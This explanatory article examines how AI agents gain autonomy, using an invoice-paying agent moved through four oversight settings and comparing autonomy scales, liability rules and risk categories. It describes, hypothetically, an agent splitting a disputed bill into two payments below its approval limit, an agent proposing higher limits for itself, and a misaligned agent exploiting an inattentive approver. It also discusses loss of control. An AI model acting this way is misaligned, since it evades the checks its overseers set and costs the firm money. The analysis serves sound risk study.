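# Gradual autonomy in AI systems and the risks it adds to misuse

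## From tools that answer to systems that act

Autonomy is the extent to which an AI system operates without human involvement. Early chatbots had very little. A person typed a question, a language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) returned an answer, and nothing further happened until the person acted on it. Developers have since connected these models to software that runs code, sends messages and makes payments. A model with such connections is an AI agent, and people now give agents whole jobs. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on everyday, office and technical work, includes typical requests such as rebooking a train journey after a disruption, handling a customer's return under the shop's rules, and checking invoices against purchase orders.

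An AI system's wrong answer causes harm only if someone believes it and acts on it, whereas an agent's wrong action has already taken effect by the time anyone reads about it. As agents carry out longer tasks with fewer human checks, they can cause harm that neither the developer nor the user wanted. Many researchers argue that this risk differs in kind from the older risk of people misusing a tool, though others doubt that it needs its own category.

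### How a model becomes an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. Turning it into an agent takes a second program, which developers call scaffolding or a harness, that reads the text and acts on some of it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle between model and harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

1. The software assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the tools available, a description of the working environment and the user's request.
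2. The model processes the prompt and produces one of two things: a final message to the user, or a request to use a tool, such as "list the files in this folder".
3. If the model has requested a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, whose next output can take the result into account.

The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request, or until a person steps in. The model only proposes actions, and the software executes them. For example, to process a bill for printer paper, the model requests the email and then the matching purchase order, and the software returns the text of each. The amounts agree, so the model requests a payment draft, the software creates one, and the model tells the user that the draft is ready.

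The user may see only the first and last messages of this exchange. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool requests before it returns control to the user, and that the closing message is often the least important part of its output. A coding agent's main output is the code it has changed on somebody's machine. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about errands such as booking a ticket. The agent's summary can describe a ticket that was never issued, so checking the result means checking the state of the booking system.

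The prompt grows with every step of a job, and a model can take in only so much text at once. When the prompt gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, so late in a long task the model is working from a condensed record of the earlier steps.

People can limit the agent's loop by deciding beforehand which tools and accounts it may use (its permissions), having it pause for approval, or stopping it after a fixed number of rounds. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recommends such stopping conditions and warns that an agent's errors can compound. Some limits are enforced more strictly than others. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a restricted area of the computer, but tools from elsewhere must enforce their own restrictions. The model receives guidance on when to ask the user for permission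 as text in the prompt, like any other instruction.

Plenty of older office software also acts without a person at the keyboard, but it differs from agents in who picks the steps. *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own sequence. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction using the example of an invoice. The work is manual if an employee registers the invoice, even when a machine fills in the fields. It is automated if a bot takes the invoice from an email, extracts the data and enters them by a programmed routine, and autonomous if the software itself decides what to do. These terms are often used more loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent", and definitions of autonomy vary as well.

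### Misuse, malfunction and structural risk

The usual way of sorting harms from AI goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Most discussion at the time divided the risks into misuse and accidents, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this left out a third category, structure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, uses nearly the same division under the names malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

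Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to intentionally cause harm. For example, a fraudster posing as a firm's regular supplier might have a chatbot write a polished email giving new bank details for the next payment.

Malfunction is unintended harm caused by a system not working as its developers or users wanted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such harms accidents. One example from Bengio and colleagues is an AI system that cited a reduced fare for bereaved passengers when no such fare existed.

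Structural risk is the risk of harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, with no single culprit or fault. Job applications are an example. Tailoring a letter to the post used to take effort, so a tailored letter gave the employer some information about the applicant. Language models made tailoring easy, as their makers intended, and nobody involved meant any harm. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) used data from the online labour platform Freelancer.com to simulate a market in which written applications no longer carry any information about ability. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

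That result comes from a simulation of the market, but more direct evidence also shows the signal weakening. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a large platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. After the platform introduced it, the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%. Employers turned to work histories instead, so the lasting damage may be smaller than the simulation implies, at least for applicants who have a work history.

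Misuse, accidents and structural risk call for different remedies. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, and preventing accidents means engineering systems more carefully. Structural risk is harder to address because, in many situations, changing any one person's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as designed, but on one prominent reading, which historians still debate, their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise.

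A single event can fall under more than one heading. When an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash looks like a malfunction, but competition and pressure within the company also contributed to it.

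This scheme covers agents mostly under malfunction. Bengio and colleagues argue that agents' failures can do more harm than a chatbot's because people have fewer chances to intervene first. They also put loss of control under the same heading as the invented bereavement fare. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. One question still to be settled in the debate about autonomy is whether it is useful to group the two together.

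### An agent that pays the bills

A firm that receives 400 supplier invoices a month might have an AI agent process them and, over a year or two, move the agent through four settings.

| Setting | What the agent does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Checks each invoice and drafts a payment | A clerk checks every draft and sends the payment |
| B | Drafts each payment and sends it after approval | A clerk approves or rejects every payment |
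| C | Pays anything under 5,000 euros unasked | A clerk approves the larger payments |
| D | Also chooses suppliers and proposes its own limits | A manager accepts or rejects the proposed limits, and a clerk approves payments above them |

Setting A is now ordinary office software. Microsoft's Payables Agent turns emailed bills into draft purchase invoices, and a person must review and approve every draft before it enters the books. If the agent misreads an amount, the mistake stays in the draft until a clerk reviews it, and it reaches the books only if the clerk misses it.

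The move to Setting B hardly changes the clerk's day. If checking and sending a payment takes five minutes, and checking and approving one takes three, the firm saves about 13 hours a month, and somebody still looks at every invoice. But the agent now has permission to move money, and only the approval step stands between a mistaken request and a payment. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a trial by the payment-software firms BILL and Billtrust and the card network Visa, in which agents start and complete payments that the buyer has already approved. *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (PYMNTS, 2026), an article in the payments trade press, reports that small businesses showed more interest in AI that tracks their bills than in AI that pays them, so demand may lag behind supply.

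In Setting B, the agent also has to take over from the clerk when a payment system's reply leaves it unclear whether a payment went through. A clerk would look at the account. Zhu and colleagues built this situation into twelve of their tasks and ran them on 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. When the operation had gone through, the agents completed 67 of 180 runs, about as many as the 70 of 180 they completed when replies were clear. When it had not gone through, they completed 14 of 180. In 235 of the 310 runs where the unclear reply came up, the agent did not manage to check what had happened or to try again. An invoice agent that failed in this way would often leave a supplier unpaid. The test did not include the strongest closed models, which may well do better.

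With Setting C, the savings become large. Suppose that 340 of the 400 invoices are for less than 5,000 euros. The clerk now approves only the other 60 each month, which takes three hours instead of 20. The limit is cautious for any one payment, but it doesn't cap the total. If the small invoices average 900 euros, the firm pays out 306,000 euros every month without anyone looking first.

Some advice to smaller companies would allow a version of this. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper with no field study, recommends that an agent handle standard cases alone only once a firm has stable measurements and controls, and that it pass every deviation to a person. The paper lists autonomous high-value payments among the unsuitable places to start.

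Setting D removes a different sort of work. People in purchasing no longer compare suppliers or negotiate with them, and people in finance no longer decide how much the agent can spend without asking. Parts of this already exist. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* describes procurement agents that analyse the market, negotiate with suppliers and have the authority to close the deal. Firms that use such agents are still deciding how much authority to give them, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

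In Setting D a person still formally has the last word, because the agent only proposes its limits. But after six months without apparent problems, the agent might recommend raising its limit from 5,000 euros to 8,000 and attach its record. The manager, who has not looked at a small payment in that time, would have to rely mostly on the agent's own evidence. The firm has also removed a safeguard, perhaps without noticing. Companies usually have one person choose a supplier and another pay it, so that a fraud or mistake has to get past both. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, procurement, accounting and payments can put such controls under a single identity.

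Each step saves hours and follows a period in which the previous setting seemed to work, so none looks reckless. Setting A also carries risks. A forged invoice can fool both the agent and the clerk, both can miss a misplaced decimal point, and the firm may feel that it has to cut its accounts department if rivals cut theirs.

The move from Setting A to Setting D may add a new kind of risk, or only more of the kinds that A already carried. If it does add a new kind, that risk might begin in Setting B, when the agent first gets access to the money; in Setting C, when payments first go out without anyone seeing them; or in Setting D, when the agent starts to shape its own limits. It might also have no starting point and grow with every check that the firm drops.

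## How autonomy is defined

People call an AI agent "more autonomous" after any of three separate changes. When a firm moves its invoice agent from Setting B to Setting C, the clerk stops approving payments under 5,000 euros. Most people would say the agent has become more autonomous, even though its model and the bills it has to pay stay the same. They might say so again if a better model enabled it to close a whole month's accounts in one run, or if it began to decide for itself what the accounts department should achieve.

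### Supervision, ability and goals

"Autonomous" most often means that a system acts without supervision, so that nobody approves its steps and perhaps nobody watches them. This kind of autonomy depends on what people allow, so a firm can grant it by removing a check and withdraw it the next day.

Autonomy can also mean the ability to finish long tasks alone. This is a capability, so changing the settings of a model that loses track after ten steps will not produce it. Many researchers treat this ability as a measure of autonomy. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, expresses it as a time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a given success rate. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) sets out the scales used in several fields, including one drawn from METR's work that runs from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of a week or a month.

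Philosophers tend to use "autonomy" in a more demanding sense, to mean the ability to choose one's own goals. The word comes from the Greek for giving oneself the law. An agent that books the cheapest train because its user asked it to has no autonomy in this sense, even if the job takes a long time and nobody supervises it.

A system can have any one of these without the other two. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs in the background of an application and does large volumes of calculations without supervision. It need not be able to carry out a long and varied task, and it has no influence over what it calculates or why.

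A model can just as easily have ability without freedom. One that could close the month's accounts unaided may be used in Setting B, where it has to wait for a clerk before every payment. Goal-setting without ability or freedom is rarer in practice. An example would be an agent that reads the firm's accounts every Monday and sets the firm a goal for the week, such as lower energy bills, but can't act until a manager agrees and, even with permission, loses track of the task after five steps.

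In firms the three will often rise together, because people drop checks on agents that seem not to need them. But this depends on people's judgement, and a test showing that a model can complete day-long tasks doesn't show that anyone lets it do them. A firm can also leave a weak agent unsupervised. The open-weight agents that Zhu and colleagues tested usually failed to follow up an unclear reply. Removing the clerk would make them more autonomous but no better at the job.

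### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and leave aside whether a machine can truly intend anything. An agent's tools affect its agency. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it is designed to run without its user. Giving an agent many tools increases its agency, but it has less autonomy if it keeps asking its user for feedback.

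Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from capability. Developers can make a highly capable agent ask before every step, or let a less capable one work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Feng and colleagues therefore treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, which developers can make deliberately instead of letting autonomy rise as models improve. Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role.

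| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Controls the user must have | Examples, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and directs the work | Control of the plan, and a say before any action | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks with the user | A way to take over the agent's work and hand it back, and a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
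| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck, when the risk is high or when it needs approval | Approval of consequential actions, and adjustable conditions for asking | Devin, Manus |
| 5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | An emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

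Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools, computer and request fixed to show that the levels don't depend on skill. In their example, the user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. A user acting as an operator does the research with help from the agent, such as suggested search terms or a summary of a report. A user acting as a collaborator edits a plan the agent has drafted, keeps some tasks, such as the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time.

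A consultant can comment on the agent's work, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over or edit the work. The agent contacts an approver only about obstacles and consequential steps. For example, when choosing a format for the finished report, a Level 3 agent might ask the consultant what they need from it, whereas a Level 4 agent picks a bullet-pointed document and asks the approver for a yes or no. An observer receives the finished report and can read the activity logs or shut the agent down, but cannot redirect it.

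The best level depends on the task. Level 1 suits expert work where mistakes have serious consequences, and Level 4 suits jobs with many minor decisions. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for agents in sealed-off environments and for material so complex that human intervention would only add errors.

Under this definition, the "user" can be another AI agent. If the firm had a second agent approve every payment, the invoice agent would still have an approver, although no human ever saw a payment. Measured by human involvement, its autonomy would have risen sharply. The definition also concerns the system's design, so a clerk who approves all 400 drafts without reading them does not change the level. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of Level 4.

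### Placing the invoice agent

Setting C fits the scale best. The 5,000-euro limit is just the sort of adjustable condition for seeking approval that an approver should have.

Setting A falls somewhere between Levels 1 and 2. Nothing leaves the firm until the clerk acts, as at Level 1, but the agent starts on each invoice without waiting for a request. The clerk can rewrite any draft, as a collaborator could at Level 2, but the clerk and the agent hardly communicate, whereas Feng and colleagues expect the richest communication at that level.

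Setting B is even harder to classify, because a reader could defend either Level 4 or Level 1. The clerk approves or rejects payments, which sounds like Level 4. But the description of Level 1 also includes agents that propose actions and wait for approval before carrying them out, and Feng and colleagues give an agent that has to consult its user before every action as an example of low autonomy.

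Setting D stays at Level 4 because a clerk still approves the large payments and a manager still decides on the limits. The scale has no level for an agent that proposes when it must ask for approval, but Feng and colleagues raise the related worry that a misaligned agent (one pursuing aims its users did not intend) could exploit an inattentive approver to gain more autonomy.

If Setting B counts as Level 4, moving to Setting C doesn't change the level, even though most payments now go out without anyone checking them first. The scale records the user's role, but not how many actions fall outside that role or how much harm they could do. It can also assign different levels to agents that pose about the same risks. For example, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that can earn money by itself and another that can do so with a simple approval.

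Feng and colleagues also sketch a test. An agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The least help it needs to succeed determines its level of autonomy. But an agent can fail the unaided round either because its developers built it to stop and ask, which is a matter of autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it, or because it isn't good enough at the tasks. The test would therefore assign a low level of autonomy to an incompetent agent, even if a firm leaves it running all night.

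### Older scales of automation

Engineers were ranking machines by autonomy decades before language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms. A ten-level scale that goes back to this work starts with a person doing everything. At Level 2 the computer offers a set of options, at Level 3 it narrows them down, and at Level 4 it recommends one. At Level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at Level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At Level 7 the computer acts and then always informs the person, at Level 8 it informs them only if asked, and at Level 9 only if it decides to. At Level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

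This scale measures how a person and a computer divide a single decision, so it describes the invoice agent fairly well. Setting B is Level 5. Setting C is Level 5 for the large payments. For the small ones, it is Level 7 if the clerk receives a list of them and Level 8 if the clerk has to ask for it.

A single decision is only part of most jobs, however. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They distinguished four:

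- gathering information
- analysing it
- choosing an action
- carrying the action out

Each function can have its own level, so a single number can't describe the whole arrangement. In Setting B, the invoice agent collects the bills and compares them with the purchase orders by itself, the clerk makes the final choice, and the agent then sends the money. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. The clerk in Setting B, for example, approves work that the agent has finished, which is a different job from preparing it.

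The best-known scale of autonomy is for cars and comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. It grades cars by which parts of the driving they handle, who takes over when something goes wrong, and where they can operate. Level 0 has no automation. A Level 1 car assists with steering or speed, and a Level 2 car assists with both. At Level 3 the car drives itself but needs a human to take over when something goes wrong, at Level 4 it can handle those situations without a human, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere.

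A car's automation level indicates whether the person in the front seat must keep watching the road, which is much of what a driver needs to know. It doesn't measure how well the car drives. A Level 4 shuttle might be confined to one slow route around an airport, while a Level 2 car can go almost anywhere with an attentive driver.

Several recent scales for AI agents borrow from these, and Lassiter and Bent compare four of them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel adapt the driving levels to rank agents by how much of the work they do alone. The OECD has four levels, from systems that only recommend to systems that act without human involvement. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank AI systems by their role, from tool to agent.

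Two scales of autonomy use the label "consultant" differently. In the scale by Morris and colleagues, a consultant is an AI system that gives substantial help when a person calls on it, and this is Level 2. In the scale by Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the person whom the agent asks for advice, and this is Level 3. Customers therefore learn very little from an advertisement for a "Level 3 agent" unless they know which scale the supplier is using.

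### Choosing goals

All the scales so far assume that a person supplies the goal. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the philosophical sense of autonomy and uses a three-level model that Bernard Zeigler proposed in 1990. A Level 1 system achieves objectives that people have set, a Level 2 system also adapts to changes in its environment, and a Level 3 system can develop its own objectives. The paper calls an AI system fully autonomous if it is at Level 3 and no human responsibly oversees it.

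Full autonomy therefore means something different here than it does for Feng and colleagues. Their observer-level agent works without help from its user, but it would not be fully autonomous by this definition because it writes the report the user requested. The agent that sets the firm a new aim every Monday would not qualify either, because a manager has to agree before anything happens.

The most alarming case that Adewumi and colleagues discuss is a system that replaces the goal people gave it with one that harms them. That would be misalignment, but goal-setting and misalignment can each occur without the other. A laboratory might want a research agent to choose its own questions, and an agent can do damage while pursuing exactly the objective that a careless person gave it.

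Goal-setting also comes in degrees, which a three-level model obscures. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, lists the ability to work from high-level goals without detailed instructions as one mark of an agent. The instruction "Pay this invoice" leaves an agent almost nothing to decide. "Keep our suppliers paid on time" leaves it to decide which supplier matters most when cash is short, and "find us good suppliers" leaves it to decide how to weigh price against reliability. By Setting D, the agent may be making such choices every week because the firm never fully specified its goals, even though the firm never asked it to choose them.

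### What the law means by it

The definition of an AI system in the European Union's AI Act covers systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The Act, as quoted by Cihon and colleagues, explains that such systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the phrase excludes only systems that work solely under full manual control.

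The Act thus uses autonomy mainly to determine what counts as an AI system, and a small amount is enough. Settings A to D would all qualify, since even in Setting A the agent produces a draft that no person dictated. The phrase mentions levels, but the Act doesn't define any. As Interface explains, the Act's obligations depend instead mainly on what a system is for and, with general-purpose models, how capable they are. Classifying the invoice agent as autonomous under the Act therefore doesn't show whether anyone checks its payments.

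An older and more demanding definition comes from 2005 guidance by the US standards agency NIST, which Cihon and colleagues also cite. It described an unmanned system as fully autonomous if the system was expected to accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention. Its levels of autonomy depended partly on the mission's complexity and the environment's difficulty. The scale therefore combined supervision with ability, and a machine could move up it by handling rougher ground under the same amount of human control.

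### The case against a single ladder

Some of the sharpest criticism of autonomy levels came from people who wanted more autonomous machines. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving up the debate over how to define levels. The Board also thought the armed forces were using too little autonomy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*.

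The Board's objection follows from its definition of autonomy. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing for the defence industry, gives that definition as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, within set boundaries, self-governing. Under this definition, autonomy belongs to an action, so a drone that holds its altitude automatically while a person chooses where it flies has no overall level of autonomy. The Board proposed that designers instead consider the scope of control at each rank of the organisation, how the work changes over the course of a mission, and what they trade away when they shift a task between people and machines.

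In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argue that autonomy has more than one dimension. They distinguish self-sufficiency, a system's ability to look after itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. These correspond roughly to ability and lack of supervision, and a machine with much of one and little of the other is hard to place on a single scale. They also argue that autonomy doesn't divide into clearly separated levels, and that how autonomous a system is depends on the task and the situation.

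The invoice agent supports these claims. In Setting C, a person must approve a payment of 6,000 euros but not one of 4,000. The agent may also be safe to leave unsupervised in an ordinary week but unsafe when a long-standing supplier suddenly changes its bank details. A single number for the whole agent has to average over such differences, and it can stay the same while more of the agent's work goes unsupervised.

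Defenders of levels could assign one to each function in each kind of situation, as Parasuraman and colleagues partly did. This would be more accurate, but few managers would read the resulting grid, and much of the appeal of a single scale is that customers, insurers and courts can use it.

### Levels as a way to assign responsibility

Interface defends autonomy levels on practical grounds of that kind. If an agent causes harm that neither its developer nor its user wanted, a court has to decide who should have prevented it, which depends on who could have. British law already applies a version of this principle to cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car is not criminally liable for how it drives while it is driving itself. A 2018 act protects that person from civil claims. Insurers pay the victims promptly and can then recover the money from whoever could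 best have prevented the accident.

Interface proposes five levels for AI agents along similar lines. An agent's level depends on how broad its tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can reach. At Levels 1 to 3, users would normally be liable. At Levels 4 and 5, more of the liability would shift to developers, including both the firms that build the model and those that build the scaffolding around it. At Level 5, a court might hold developers liable without proof of carelessness, as the law sometimes does for abnormally dangerous activities. This would give developers a reason to build in approval steps for financial transactions, because these would lower the agent's autonomy level and the developers' legal risk.

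Interface acknowledges in its brief that cars need official authorisation before they may drive themselves in Britain, while agents have no equivalent. It also notes that no self-driving cars were in regular use on British roads at the time, so there was little evidence that the scheme worked. Finally, it warns that users who can escape liability by giving up control have a reason to give up too much. Interface therefore wants both sides to keep some liability, with users still answerable for deciding to deploy an agent and for choosing which one.

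That last problem is especially serious for agents in offices. A car's manufacturer decides whether the car can drive itself, but it was the firm, not the developer, that moved the invoice agent to Setting C, to save the clerk's time. If the agent then pays a forged bill for 4,900 euros, a rule that shifts responsibility to the developer as autonomy rises would reward the firm for removing its own check.

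The reply to the critics is still somewhat convincing, because a legal rule doesn't need a level for the whole system. The test in the British act is whether the car was driving itself at the time. A court could likewise ask who controlled the disputed payment, which is close to how the Defense Science Board wanted people to think about autonomy. The levels would then help classify actions, and nobody would have to decide how autonomous the agent is overall.

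### Scoring an agent from its code

Cihon and colleagues, who include researchers at GitHub, Microsoft and the University of Oxford, tried to measure an agent's autonomy by reading the code that connects the model to its tools, without running the agent. They scored the code on five attributes, grouped under impact and oversight, instead of using a single scale. Each attribute has three grades.

| Heading | Attribute | Least autonomous | Most autonomous |
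|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code it writes |
| Impact | Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Full access to the internet and to the machine it runs on |
| Oversight | Orchestration (how the steps follow one another) | A fixed sequence | No set end to the exchanges between agents |
| Oversight | Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
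| Oversight | Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

They tried the method on AutoGen, a free software framework for building agents, because it has explicit settings for many of the relevant choices. One setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never. Another determines whether code runs inside a container, which is sealed off to protect the rest of the computer. Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications and then agreed on a result for each.

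Eight of the ten applications received the highest grade for actions, and seven never consulted the user. All ten kept some record of what they did. Developers had mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, so whoever writes a framework's defaults may influence the autonomy of many agents at once. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default and ran code outside the protective container.

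Cihon and colleagues measured how closely the three researchers' scores agreed before they settled on joint ones. Overall agreement was 0.64, which counts as substantial, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was highest on orchestration, at 0.67, and on the human in the loop, at 0.65. It fell to 0.47 for observability, since a log that helps a developer may mean nothing to a user, and to 0.30 for actions, because developers can add tools of their own that the standard settings don't show. Trained readers of an agent's code thus agreed least about what it can do, the attribute that most directly affects how much harm it could cause. Ten applications are too few to show whether better instructions would improve agreement.

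Cihon and colleagues define autonomy more broadly than Feng and colleagues do, because they include impact. The calculator agent has high autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale because nobody supervises it. The code-based scoring would give it the highest grade for having no user involved but only the middle grade for its actions, because a calculator is a ready-made tool for one specific job. Including impact is useful for assessing risk, and scoring it separately from user involvement preserves a distinction that a single level would lose.

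The grades are coarse, though. An agent with ready-made tools for specific actions gets the middle grade on the actions attribute whether those tools draft payments or send them, so Settings A and B would score the same on it. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with approvals. They ask whether an agent that needs permission only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it before every mouse click, and answer that it may depend on which actions require permission. One agent in a system can also consult the user consistently while a dozen others work with no human input.

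Feng and colleagues object that code cannot show how an agent and its user interact. This applies strongly to the invoice agent, because Settings B and C might differ only by a number in a table of payment rules (0 in B and 5,000 in C), stored well away from the code a reviewer would read.

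## The argument that autonomy adds a category of risk

Suppose the firm's invoice agent is in Setting C, where it makes payments under 5,000 euros without approval, and is instructed to pay suppliers on time. A bill for 7,200 euros is about to become overdue. The clerk is holding it back because half the goods arrived broken, but nobody has entered the complaint in the accounts. The agent pays the bill in two instalments of 3,600 euros. The firm has now paid for broken goods, even though the supplier was honest, the clerk was careful, and the manager who wrote the instructions only wanted to stay on good terms with suppliers.

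Nobody misused the agent. People who argue that autonomy adds a category of risk have cases like this in mind, usually with much higher stakes.

1. Misuse requires a person who intends the harm.
2. An autonomous system selects steps that nobody chose and that perhaps nobody foresaw.
3. Some of those steps can do serious harm, even if everyone who built, bought and instructed the system meant well.
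4. Harm can therefore occur without any ill-intentioned person, and such harm isn't misuse.
5. Measures against misuse work by stopping people with bad intentions.
6. Those measures will therefore not prevent this harm, so it needs a category and safeguards of its own.

The claim about misuse is true by definition, at least if misuse means intended harm. The claim about unforeseen steps follows from how agents work, because the user supplies a goal and the model picks each step after receiving the result of the last one. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that some regulation assumes AI systems are fixed products whose effects always pass through a human user. This assumption does not hold for agents.

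The claim about safeguards is mostly right. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists measures against intentional harm, such as checking who the customers are, detecting malicious use and making models more secure. For unintentional harm, it lists clearer accountability and studies of why AI incidents happened. The firm in the example would pass any customer check, and no filter for malicious requests would flag an order to pay suppliers on time. But some safeguards work against both kinds of harm. A cap on total daily payments limits the losses from both a thief who has taken over the agent and the agent's own mistakes.

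The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a harm that isn't misuse doesn't necessarily need a new category. The category of malfunction already covers unintended harm.

### If everyone meant well

A simple test for any case is whether the harm would remain if every user meant well. If it would, misuse can't be the whole explanation.

The question is more useful if "user" covers everybody who deals with the system, including outsiders who feed it false information. When a fraudster sends the firm a forged invoice, for example, the agent's user is the firm, which intends no harm, and the fraudster never logs in.

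| Case | Would the harm remain if everyone meant well? | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster sends a forged invoice and the agent pays it | No | Misuse |
| The agent misreads a decimal point and pays ten times too much | Yes | Malfunction |
| The agent splits a disputed bill into two payments below its limit | Yes | Malfunction or a new category |
| Firms cut their accounts departments because their rivals have done so | Yes | Structural risk |

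In some cases, users' behavior explains only part of the harm. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in an office for about a month. Claude sold novelty metal cubes for less than they cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. If the employees had been perfectly considerate, Claude would have given smaller discounts, but it would still have sold the cubes at a loss.

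The test separates misuse from all other risks. It can't distinguish a misread decimal point from a split payment, because both would remain without misuse. The test alone therefore can't establish a new category of risk.

Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, in effect runs the test in reverse. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, imagines that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. They stand for a future AI system running in millions of copies. A national security adviser would have five worries about this new "country":

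- **Autonomy risks:** the country's own intentions might be hostile, and it might be able to dominate the world.
- **Misuse for destruction:** the country follows instructions, and terrorists use it to do far more damage than they could alone.
- **Misuse for seizing power:** a dictator or a company controls the country and uses it to dominate everyone else.
- **Economic disruption:** the country is peaceful but so productive that it causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth.
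- **Indirect effects:** the new technology changes the world so fast that it becomes unstable.

Amodei begins the discussion of misuse by supposing that people have solved the autonomy problem and that AI systems do whatever their users want. The danger from terrorists and dictators remains. Solving the autonomy problem doesn't solve misuse in this thought experiment, so autonomy risk is not just another name for misuse.

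Autonomy risk also differs from misuse in that it requires no human motive. A person needs both motive and ability to cause large-scale destruction, and Amodei fears that AI will give the ability to people who already have the motive. He rejects the view that AI systems will inevitably turn against people, but considers their training unpredictable enough for the risk to be real.

### Where official lists put it

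Official classifications put this danger in different places. Bengio and colleagues count loss of control as a malfunction but discuss it separately from reliability. They put cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use. Their section on "risks to human autonomy", under systemic risks, is about the independence of people, not machines.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, has no such division by intent. As Chin reports, it names four systemic risks:

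- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

The Code thus ranks loss of control alongside weapons of mass destruction. It also asks developers for "risk modelling" rather than "threat modelling", because the latter has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin thinks the distinction matters because a threat implies somebody who poses it, and some AI risks have no clear culprit.

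According to Chin, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, treats advanced autonomous behaviour as an agreed area of concern, along with advanced cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction.

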